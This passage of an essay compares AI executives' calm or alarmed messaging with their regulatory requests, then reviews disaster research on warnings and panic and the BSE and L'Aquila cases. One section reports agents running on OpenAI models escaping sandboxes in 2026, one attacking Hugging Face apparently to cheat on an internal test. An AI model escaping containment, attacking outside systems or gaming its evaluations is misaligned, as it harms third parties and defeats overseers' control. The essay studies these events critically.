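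In *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the R Street Institute, which opposes broad AI regulation, says that Trump probably encouraged developers to change their approach when he repealed President Biden's order on AI and replaced it with one about American dominance. The dates fit this explanation, which suggests that government had some influence on companies, whereas critics describe companies influencing the public, which then influences government.

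### Three proposals in 2026

At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again sounded worried, calling the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing" (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*, 2026).

On April 6 OpenAI followed with a 13-page paper of policy ideas, which Altman compared to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The ideas ranged from public wealth funds to a shorter working week. OpenAI wrote in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the transition will be gradual. But it called the ideas exploratory and invited others to refine them. The proposal closest to a safety law, as listed in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, was to develop auditing standards and "prepare for a future"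 in which a few very capable models need audits before and after release. This suggested that a bill or standard might be necessary later, but did not provide either.

*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to OpenAI's paper. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the proposals were huge political undertakings that would not happen by themselves, and on that reading he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thought OpenAI could prove otherwise by putting the industry's political money and lobbying skill behind the agenda. Soribel Feliz, who advised the Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, said participants in its nine AI policy forums had already made all the same points, and that the mechanisms were missing.

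Leicht's charge shows that alarm can also delay a law. A company that says society needs a new tax system and a new social contract may draw attention away from a modest bill on incident reporting that could pass this year. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, found the paper a real improvement and praised its ideas on audits and incident reporting, though he objected to the political spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that favours the AI industry. The committee was campaigning against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a safety and transparency law that contains some of the policies OpenAI was now endorsing.

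In its next proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), OpenAI wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". It asked Congress to turn the common core of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law. Large developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report critical incidents, guard their model files and protect whistleblowers. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences". In 13 months, OpenAI had moved from asking for no safety law to asking for several legal duties.

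Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, once it had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty, even if testing was unfinished. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have refused a licence, whereas the 2026 blueprint would rely on publicity by requiring developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain their response.

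OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. This would matter little if Congress passed strong rules, but if the rules were weak, states could no longer go further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the blueprint appeared one day after a White House order on AI security and alongside a bipartisan draft bill in the House, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The timing suggests that OpenAI was trying to shape a law it expected to come anyway. Still, Mowshowitz, who had read the 2025 essay as a plea not to regulate OpenAI, was mostly favourable. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he approved of giving the job to CAISI rather than the National Security Agency and called the plan's principles "an excellent start", although he thought some of them conflicted.

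Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the request six weeks later. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urged states to copy one another's laws until a national one replaced them, and warned against "policy creep", meaning extra duties individual states might add. He also cited Altman's proposal in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum that would set standards and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules.

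### From the Hugging Face attack to limits on superintelligence

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. It reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on one of OpenAI's internal tests. Days later a podcast published the interview in which Altman said humanity was now in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman expected the result to be "hugely positive" and "awesome for the world". Brian Jackson, an analyst Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the agent had been pursuing a task people gave it, and that OpenAI could still shut it down.

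OpenAI's immediate response was voluntary. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, it paused parts of its training for two weeks, kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, and introduced tighter sandboxes and closer monitoring.

In an August interview, Altman warned that a few companies or people might end up deciding how AI changes society (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* adds that he was concerned about AI acting on its own and escaping human control, and that observers took his remarks on concentrated power as a jab at Amodei. In September, after another agent got out of a sandbox, OpenAI again paused training and testing, this time of its most capable models. That month Altman told the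 UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI.

On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should empower people, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) summarises their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs should agree on limits, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and each lab should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

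For measuring progress they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a test text has N words and the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that actually came i-th, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely words each time. A better model scores lower. (Models actually predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.) Perplexity is appealing because different labs can run the same calculation on the same text and compare results. But it measures only the model. If a lab gives an existing model better tools, or has a thousand copies work together, the system can achieve much more with the same score. The score also doesn't show how far a system exceeds a person at running a company or finding flaws in software, so somebody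 would have to decide which score corresponds to which limit.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman left out where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, and what would happen to a lab that did not, though they did write that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an online commentary, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little too harsh, because a lab that had to prove its safeguards to an outsider before going further would face a real limit. Without the outsider, the lab decides for itself when it has proved enough.

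OpenAI argued that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". This is a good argument for a law, since a reckless competitor can ignore a voluntary agreement, but Altman and Brockman instead asked for a commitment from every frontier lab. Their policy statement was perhaps OpenAI's most alarmed in tone, but it was much vaguer about enforcement than the June blueprint.

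### Amodei and the people who call alarm harmful

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned about AI more consistently than Altman. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. Baker thought this dislike was feeding opposition to data centres and could make America lose its lead, and he wanted Amodei to present a more positive picture. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Sacks opposed any agency for AI, calling it "a DMV for AI", as Cruz had in 2025. He predicted queues of models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

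Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies, including itself, and leave smaller competitors alone. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, and others apply only to the most advanced models. If so, Anthropic partly meets the test of whether a company accepts duties that burden it more than its rivals. The exemptions protect start-ups but do less for a mid-sized challenger just above the threshold. Amodei also denied that warnings were the main cause of public hostility, which he attributed to a lack of trust that no "glitzy marketing campaign" would repair. Kahn sided with him on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

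Amodei has not always asked for laws when warning about AI. Landymore reports that on November 30, the day of OpenAI's statement, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development because AI might soon improve itself without human help. Anthropic's 14-day wait was voluntary and much shorter than the 60 days Amodei had previously called for.

### Whether calm and opposition to regulation moved together

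| Date | What Altman or OpenAI said about AI | What they asked for | Type of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Serious risks, large benefits | Licences, tests before release, audits | Binding law |
| May 2025 | AGI within Trump's term, a bright future | Infrastructure, and no heavy-handed prior approval | Against strict binding law |
| June 2025 | The transition will feel manageable | Nothing specific | Neither |
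| April 2026 | Small policy changes will not be enough | Discussion of many ideas, including future audits | Neither |
| June 2026 | AI that improves AI may outrun existing institutions | Legal duties and compulsory tests, without a power to block release | Binding law |
| July 2026 | The singularity has begun and will be very good | Matching state laws, then a federal one | Binding law |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training after an escape | Standards that countries share | Shared standards |
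| November 2026 | People could lose control of the future | Limits that labs agree on | Shared standards |

In 2025, optimism and resistance to regulation went together, as critics of the gradualness claims would expect. That pattern did not hold in 2026. Altman was cheerful about the singularity in the same month that Lehane was asking for binding law, and OpenAI's gravest statement, in November, included a request for shared limits but no proposal for enforcing them. Altman's tone was a good guide to OpenAI's legislative position in 2023 and 2025, but it was often misleading after that.

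Politics probably explains more of the change in companies' requests than tone does. But the change of president cannot explain all of it, because Trump was in office both when Altman called prior approval disastrous and when OpenAI asked for compulsory evaluations. By June 2026 California and New York had also passed laws. A company that already has to follow two sets of state rules loses less from a federal law, and gains something if that law replaces the state rules.

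The sequence of dates does not establish motives, because two explanations would produce much the same table. Altman may have sincerely become less worried between 2023 and 2025, as hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without catastrophe, and then become alarmed when OpenAI's own agents began escaping. Or he may have told each audience roughly what it wanted to hear.

Public statements also leave out much of what companies do. OpenAI's published proposals, for example, don't mention its lobbying against SB 1047 or Brockman's donations to Leading the Future.

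The effect of the statements also can't be determined from the dates, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done if Altman had kept asking for licences. He asked for them in 2023, before a friendly committee and with plenty of alarm, and three years later OpenAI was still asking Congress for a federal law.

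## What disaster research found about normalcy bias and panic

Altman expects people to get used to AI, and his critics fear they will do so too easily. Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied a similar problem by asking people who received warnings of floods, hurricanes and nuclear accidents what they did next. Their findings are mainly relevant to the first step in the causal chain, how a message affects people's sense of threat, and to the defenders' claim that calm messages prevent panic.

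### Normalcy bias and the 80 per cent figure

In disaster research, normalcy bias means underestimating how likely a disaster is or how much it will disrupt life. The sociologist Thomas Drabek wrote in a 1986 inventory of disaster research that people first respond to a warning with disbelief. In 1994 two Israeli reserve officers who had helped coordinate care for Gulf War victims described an opposite error, "abnormalcy bias", which means underestimating how well victims will cope. Claims that the AI transition will feel gradual could reduce abnormalcy bias while reinforcing normalcy bias. Altman may be right that people are more adaptable than anyone supposes, but his listeners may still underestimate what they will have to adapt to.

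Assuming that nothing is wrong is often sensible. The hazard researcher Michael Lindell told the journalist Amanda Ripley, in *How to Get Out Alive* (2005), that most people never experience a disaster, so the most reasonable first reaction is to think that this can't be one. Researchers can show that someone's calm was biased only if they know how great the danger was. They can find this out after a hurricane, but nobody can yet do so for superintelligence. A critic who says the public suffers from normalcy bias about AI is therefore assuming that the danger is large, just as Thierer assumes it is small when he calls the fear a panic.

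Popular accounts often claim that 70 or 80 per cent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* gives "about 70%" and lists four publications without saying which one supplied the number. One of them is Time, which published Ripley's article. Ripley wrote that 10 to 15 per cent of people stay calm and act quickly, another 15 per cent or fewer lose control, and the vast majority do very little. That leaves at least 70 per cent in the last group, which may be how io9 got its figure. Ripley does mention 70 per cent elsewhere, but as the minimum share of World Trade Center survivors who talked to other people before trying to leave on September 11, 2001.

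The higher figure has a similar history. Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) credits the psychologist John Leach with a "10/80/10 rule", in which the 80 per cent are stunned. Robinson and Higgins (2012), in *When Disaster Strikes*, put the stunned group at 65 to 80 per cent and cite a 1994 book by Leach, though they warn that psychological research on the subject is limited. Before Leach's book, the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst estimated in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* that a majority of victims are stunned and bewildered. Leach's own review of the field, *Survival psychology* (2011), gave no such percentages. It reported tests of memory and attention, including one in which parachutists did worse on a memory task shortly before a jump than on an ordinary day.

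All these versions describe people who are stunned once the plane has crashed or the ship is sinking. Leach's *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004), which Ripley cites, also deals with the first moments of an accident. Normalcy bias is about whether people believe a warning, which may come days earlier. Even as an estimate of shock, 80 per cent is probably too high. *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1973) cites a study of a random sample of people in a disaster area, in which at most 14 per cent showed even the early stages of shock. In a laboratory experiment that Ripley describes, about 45 per cent of people stopped moving or speaking for at least 30 seconds when they had to perform unfamiliar tasks under pressure. The figure of 70 or 80 per cent is not a sound measure of normalcy bias, and it cannot predict how many people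 will ignore warnings about AI.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

The evidence on how people respond to warnings is much better. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews decades of it to help officials plan for nuclear accidents. According to the review, a person has to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them, decide what to do and then do it. People rarely act on the first warning. They check it by calling relatives, watching the neighbours and turning on the radio, and they repeat the whole sequence whenever they learn something new.

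A message that interferes with one step can greatly reduce the number of people who act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people get through each of the six steps, so that 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, end up acting. If a reassuring message halves the share who think the danger applies to them, from 90 to 45 per cent, only 27 per cent act, even though everyone has heard the same warning and just as many believe it.

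Reassurance can also delay people while they are checking with others. Elia Zedeño was on the 73rd floor of the World Trade Center's Tower 1 when the plane hit. She shouted to ask what was happening, hoping someone would shout back that everything was fine. A colleague screamed at her to get out of the building, and years later she still wondered what she would have done if the colleague had said nothing. Ripley writes that many people in Tower 2 lingered because they were following "fatally flawed directions to stay put".

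Most people check a warning with those they know. Dynes and Quarantelli describe a flood in Denver in which about half the families first heard the warning on radio or television, but two thirds of those families heard it with other relatives. Only 9 per cent of households tried to check with officials. They conclude that who people are with when they receive a warning influences their response more than its wording does. If the same is true of AI, a worker's response to Altman's forecast will depend more on what colleagues make of it than on the forecast itself.

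Official messages failed during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Mileti and Peek report that people who knew an employee of Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, were less likely to leave. The employees may have reassured them, but these people may also have been better informed or already inclined to trust the company. Overall, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83 per cent of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

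Mileti and Peek's example of an inconsistent message is officials saying, during a nuclear accident, that radioactive material may escape and that nobody should worry. Altman's a16z interview was inconsistent in a similar way, because it mixed a calm forecast with a warning of harm. Some listeners will probably remember only the part that suits them. Others may conclude, as many did near Three Mile Island, that the people in charge don't know what is happening.

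Mileti and Peek recommend telling people outside the danger zone that they are safe, and explaining why, so that they don't block the roads. They say a good warning describes the hazard, where and when it will strike, what to do about it and who is giving the warning. Altman's forecast that whole classes of jobs will disappear would meet that standard if it specified which jobs, roughly when, and how the people who do them should prepare. The phrase "impressive but manageable" doesn't specify which workers are at risk.

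People who warn about AI also have to worry about false alarms. Robinson and Higgins say that emergency services should avoid them at all costs, because people learn to ignore warnings. But Mileti and Peek found that a false alarm does little damage if officials explain the mistake, and can even leave people better prepared. On their account, someone who predicted a catastrophe for 2025 would do better to explain why the prediction was wrong than to drop the subject.

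### How rare panic is

Mileti and Peek call it a myth that frightened people panic, though defenders of calm messages often assume they do. They write that people panic only under conditions that hardly ever occur in a real emergency: they are in a closed space, death is close and obvious, and there is a way out that not everybody will have time to use. Fear is a common feeling, and journalists often call it panic even when nobody is doing anything unreasonable.

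The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, traced some of the myth to bad evidence. In 1938 an American radio play about an invasion from Mars supposedly sent listeners running from their homes, and a well-known book by Hadley Cantril treated this as a case of panic. Quarantelli points out that only 12 per cent of the audience even partly believed the play was news, and that Cantril took the stories of flight from sensational newspaper reports. A Swedish radio station later broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. Karl Rosengren and colleagues surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

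People also behave well when the danger is real. Norris Johnson studied a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11, both closer to the conditions for panic than almost any flood. Most people in both helped one another. Most field studies come from the United States, and *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* cautions that people may not behave the same way everywhere. But Aguirre (2025), in *Can We Agree on Panic?*, cites a postwar American survey of Germany, which found that panic was rare among civilians even under the bombing of 1944 and 1945.

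The belief that people panic in disasters is itself harmful, because officials who expect panic hold back information. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess coined the term "elite panic", which has come to mean officials' exaggerated fear that the public will panic. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), they argue that elites may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. They draw on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They call the argument "evocative, not definitive", so it is a reason to look for elite panic in a given case but does not show how often it happens. The writer Rebecca Solnit, whom Schneier quotes in *Elite Panic*, goes further, saying that disaster sociologists have come to trust ordinary people and to be deeply critical of the institutions in charge.

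Ripley writes that Mac McLean, who had studied aircraft evacuations for 16 years at the US Federal Aviation Administration, believed more detailed safety briefings would save lives. Airline representatives repeatedly told him they did not want to scare passengers. They may have feared panic in the cabin, or that nervous customers would stop flying. An AI company that plays down a danger could have either motive, and its listeners would hear the same message either way.

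### Emergency panic and overreaction in law

Disaster research contradicts the claim that honest warnings about AI would make people stampede. The case that comes closest to supporting it is Three Mile Island, where far more people left than officials thought necessary. Even there, most of those who left blamed confusing messages, which is a reason to give clearer information rather than less. Officials have nevertheless made calming statements in cases as different as BSE (mad cow disease), the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy and COVID-19.

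Thierer and other defenders are usually worried about bad laws, and research on whether people flee disasters in panic can't test that worry. Aguirre distinguishes five meanings of panic, ranging from individual panic attacks to the anxiety of whole societies. One is panic flight, which is rare in disasters. Another is moral panic, in which part of the public demands that the state protect it from a group of people it considers dangerous, often with results that later look mistaken. Aguirre thinks moral panics are widespread.

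"Technopanic" extends the idea of moral panic from fear of a group of people to fear of a technology. Supporters of AI regulation therefore cannot answer Thierer by pointing out that people in burning buildings help each other, because people who act sensibly in a fire can still vote for a foolish law. Sunstein's experiments on vivid risks support Thierer's worry better than anything in disaster research does, but they do not show that any particular AI bill is an overreaction.

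Quarantelli also left financial panics to economists. An executive who speaks calmly about superintelligence may be trying to prevent a fall in share prices or a rush of investors out of AI companies. Disaster researchers have said little about whether that works.

### Getting used to slow change

Flood warnings last for days, whereas claims that the AI transition will feel gradual concern years, and the most useful evidence on that timescale comes from research on weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) examined how quickly people stop noticing unusual temperatures. The study collected 2.18 billion posts that 12.8 million Twitter users sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of weather words to identify posts about the weather. It compared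 the number of these posts in each county and week with how far the local temperature was from the 1981 to 1990 average for that week, controlling for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in cold weeks or unusually hot in hot, humid ones. The effect faded with repetition. Where an unusual cold spell came back in the same week for more than five years running, people no longer remarked on it. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. From these results Moore and colleagues worked out what people treat as normal in year y:

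normal(y) = w₂ × T(y−2) + w₃ × T(y−3) + … + w₈ × T(y−8)

Here T(y−2) is the difference between the temperature two years earlier and the 1981 to 1990 average, and so on. The weights w add up to 1, and the temperatures from two to four years back count most. If temperatures rise by 0.05 degrees a year for 40 years, the climate becomes 2 degrees warmer. But someone who compares this year with the plain average of the years from two to eight years ago sees a difference of only 0.25 degrees, which is five years' warming. Moore and colleagues applied their weights to 40 simulations of this century under very high emissions. Measured against what people would have come to expect, the warming almost vanished, and on average 26 per cent of years were cooler than expected.

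To check whether people had adapted to unusual temperatures or had only stopped remarking on them, Moore and colleagues measured how positive or negative the wording was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made the wording more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that continued to make them unhappy. Critics of Altman's line that "wonders become routine" argue that life can feel normal while harm goes on, and this is the best evidence for that view in disaster or climate research. However, mood on Twitter is a crude measure of harm, and Moore and colleagues looked only at average temperatures. They note that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

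These people became used to the weather by living in it, without needing anyone to reassure them. That weakens the case of critics who blame executives' speeches for public calm. If people get used to AI in the same way, the urgency may fade whether or not Altman writes essays. His essays would matter mainly by telling people that the fading is a good sign.

Habituation also depends on how fast things change. Moore and colleagues found that it hides global warming because people adjust within about five years, while the climate changes over decades. AI is changing faster. If some ability doubles every year, its present level is always about 14 times its average level from two to eight years earlier. People who adjusted as slowly as the Twitter users Moore and colleagues studied would be surprised all the time. Altman's story about the Turing test implies that people adjust within a week or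 two, in which case almost any pace would soon feel normal. Moore and colleagues' figures don't show which rate of adjustment applies to AI.

### From evacuations to legislation

Mileti and Peek argue that people respond to warnings in much the same way whether the hazard is a flood, an earthquake or a toxic chemical. These hazards strike a particular place at a particular time, and people can usually see, hear or smell something that confirms the warning. Mileti and Peek note that a flood warning is harder to believe on a sunny day. Most warnings about superintelligence arrive while the listener's chatbot is working normally, so it is reasonable to expect disbelief even without essays reassuring people about AI.

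The link to demands for regulation is much weaker, because disaster researchers measured whether people protected themselves. A family that drives away from a flood is safer for having left, but a citizen who puts effort into campaigning for an AI law makes almost no difference to whether it passes, and gets the same protection as everybody else if it does. Somebody could pass through every stage of Mileti and Peek's sequence, believe the danger is real and personal, and still reasonably decide not to campaign. Moore and colleagues think short-lived attention leaves governments fewer chances to act on climate change, but they write that more research is needed to connect what people remark on with the policies they support. Experiments that show people gradual and abrupt climate graphics come closer to testing that connection.

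Disasters and the push for AI regulation also differ in how long they last. After Mount St Helens became active, most people living nearby checked the radio at least four times a day for weeks. A federal law can take years, and disaster researchers have not tracked the same residents' alarm for that long.

Mileti and Peek report that people who think they control their own fate are more likely to believe a warning and act on it than people who leave things to chance or to powerful others. If this also holds for a long political process, the air of inevitability that Pethokoukis noticed in Altman's essay could discourage people from demanding a law even when they are very frightened.

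## Cases in which the public was told not to worry

Disaster researchers have mostly measured what households did in the hours or days after a warning. A few historical cases cover longer periods and include what governments did. One British case lasted almost ten years, and a public inquiry later released the government's records.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that cattle caught from feed containing the processed remains of other animals. British officials acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) counts 170,000 infected cattle, 4.4 million slaughtered as a precaution, and 164 British deaths from variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form.

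Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* uses the inquiry's documents to show that officials were less certain in private than in public. Early in 1988 a senior official at the agriculture ministry told colleagues there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk". In May 1990 the government's scientific advisers warned that nobody could justify a categorical claim of safety. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and on June 7 he assured MPs that science had clearly shown British beef to be "perfectly safe".

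The ministry had to both protect consumers and promote the farming industry. When first telling a minister about BSE, the chief veterinary officer warned that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and make other countries refuse British cattle. Another official opposed making farmers report cases because it "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". So at least some officials expected alarm to produce demands for rules, as critics of the gradualness claims do, and kept quiet partly for that reason.

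Some of the rules would have been cheap compared with eradicating BSE, which might have required the government to slaughter almost the whole British herd, at a cost of £12 to £15 billion. By mid-1988 vets had recorded about 1,200 visibly sick cattle, most of which farmers sold for human food. Compensating the farmers for destroying them would have cost about £1.5 million. Officials recommended such a scheme in February 1988, but the minister, John MacGregor, turned it down, asking where the offsetting savings would come from and predicting that it would hurt exports. An expert committee under Sir Richard Southwood insisted on the scheme at its first meeting that June. The government did not ban the brains and other risky offal of apparently healthy cattle until November 1989. In the intervening months, by one estimate, consumers ate 30,000 cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation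 period.

Money and exports explain much of that delay, but the reassurance also caused delays. Mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from the bones, could contain infectious nerve tissue. Officials discussed the danger at a meeting in September 1989 and, according to the minutes, agreed "not to raise it" because doing so would expose how arbitrary the planned offal ban was. In February 1990, environmental health officers asked that slaughterhouses remove the meat from a cow's head before splitting the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate it. The change was simple and cheap, and ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but civil servants talked them out of changing it. They argued that a new rule would "fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands about spinal cords, and then about nerves that nobody could remove.

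The ministry's statements had increased the downside of acting early (C in the earlier inequality about delay), because every new precaution now made ministers look as if they had been wrong. A minister who had called the risk small but real could have adopted the head-meat rule without contradicting that earlier statement.

The reassurance also seems to have weakened existing rules in practice. Unannounced inspections of slaughterhouses in 1995 found 48 per cent breaking the offal rules. A representative of the enforcement officers said they had been getting the message that there probably wasn't a problem, so the rules looked like "a bit of window dressing". That is one person's explanation, and slaughterhouses also had a financial motive to break the rules. But the ministry had told Parliament that the ban was not scientifically necessary, which is unlikely to have encouraged compliance.

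On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of CJD in young people. Over the next year the market for British beef shrank by an estimated 36 per cent in real terms, and Britain lost an export trade worth £700 million a year. The agriculture departments forecast that the crisis would cost them £4.2 billion by 2001. Spending £1.5 million in 1988 would not have prevented all of this damage, since people had already eaten many infected animals.

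The new Labour government set up an inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips, which heard from more than 600 witnesses and reported in October 2000. The inquiry wrote that officials had given out information in a way "whose object was sedation". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, it found that the government had not deliberately lied, but that its campaign of reassurance, meant to prevent consumer panic and protect exports, was a mistake. It also concluded that most of the policies were appropriate, though often late and badly enforced, and that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers.

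Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find that last conclusion hard to reconcile with the documents, and the disagreement affects how to judge the role of reassurance. If Phillips was right, the ministry's soothing messages undermined reasonable policies. If the critics are right, loyalty to the beef industry produced both the messages and the weak rules, and a more candid ministry with the same loyalty might have regulated just as little. Some evidence favours the critics. Countries such as Ireland, where one institution both promoted farming and protected consumers, generally took fewer precautions than countries such as Austria, which divided the two jobs. In 1979, a new Conservative government also dropped proposed standards for processing animal remains, years before anyone had a reason to reassure the public about BSE.

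The economists Aldy and Viscusi (2013) call Britain's mad cow affair a major policy disaster in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* and say the government's policies undermined public trust. Britain responded by creating a Food Standards Agency, which took responsibility for food safety away from the ministry that promoted farming. The failed reassurance probably left Britain with a stronger regulator than it would otherwise have built, though only 14 years after the first cases.

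Lost trust can do harm even when officials are right. After a 1998 paper wrongly linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, the government correctly told parents that the vaccine was safe, but uptake among English two-year-olds fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04. People often attribute part of the fall to distrust left by BSE. This is plausible, but newspapers promoted the vaccine scare so heavily that nobody can say how much BSE contributed.

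### The earthquake at L'Aquila

In early 2009, small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On March 30, a magnitude 4.1 tremor drove people into the streets, and many spent the night outdoors. The next day, the national Civil Protection Department held an emergency meeting of its expert commission on major risks. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013) describes an interview that the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave before the meeting. He said the tremors posed no danger and were a good sign because they were "discharging energy" from the fault. Prompted by a journalist, he also encouraged people to relax over a glass of wine.

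The meeting lasted an hour. In a phone call that police recorded for another case, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had told a local official that the meeting would be "more of a media operation" to reassure the public. The meeting may also have been meant to discredit Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician whose earthquake predictions had been frightening people.

The idea of a helpful discharge does not survive a calculation. The energy an earthquake releases depends on its magnitude, so that

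energy ratio = 10^(1.5 × difference in magnitude)

The earthquake that struck at 3:32 a.m. on April 6 had a magnitude of 6.3. It released about 2,000 times as much energy as the March 30 tremor (10^(1.5 × 2.2)), so a few dozen small tremors could hardly have used up the energy stored in the fault.

The scientists at the meeting said that nobody could predict a strong earthquake and that a swarm of small ones does not necessarily lead to a large one. Both statements were true, but the scientists did not mention that the swarm had raised the short-term chance of a strong earthquake roughly 100-fold, to something like one in a thousand. Residents who knew both figures could have kept living in the city but chosen to sleep in their cars after a bad shock.

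The local custom was to go outside after a tremor. Two moderate shocks came in the hours before the main one, but some families stayed in bed. The anthropologist Antonello Ciccozzi, who gave evidence at the trial, studied witnesses' statements and found that the image of a discharge of energy had stuck in people's minds. In *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi*, Ciccozzi (2014) argues that some victims gave up the custom because they had absorbed this idea. The prosecution put their number at 29 or more, out of about 308 deaths. Even if the prosecutors were right about every one of those cases, they did not connect more than nine in ten of the deaths to the reassurance.

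The evidence depended mostly on relatives' recollections of what the dead had decided, an obvious weakness that the defence pointed out, according to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*. When they gave these accounts, the relatives knew about the earthquake and had probably heard the wine remark many times. There are also other explanations for why people stayed indoors. Alexander and Magni (2013) interviewed 250 survivors for *Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009* and concluded that women tended to be more fatalistic than men, and so did not leave home in the three hours between a major foreshock and the earthquake. Many residents had also long underestimated the risk and trusted their houses too much. Others went out despite the reassurance. According to PreventionWeb's *Ten years after the 6 April 2009 L'Aquila earthquake*,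 the death toll could have been much higher if the foreshocks had not warned people.

Reassurance probably kept some people indoors, because the custom of going outside was well established, the message contradicted it directly, and the interval was only six days. The number of people it affected is much less certain.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had assessed and communicated the risk badly, though many scientists abroad thought Italy was punishing them for failing to predict the L'Aquila earthquake. In November 2014 appeal judges cleared six of the seven and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon 2014). Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila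 earthquake case* (2015).

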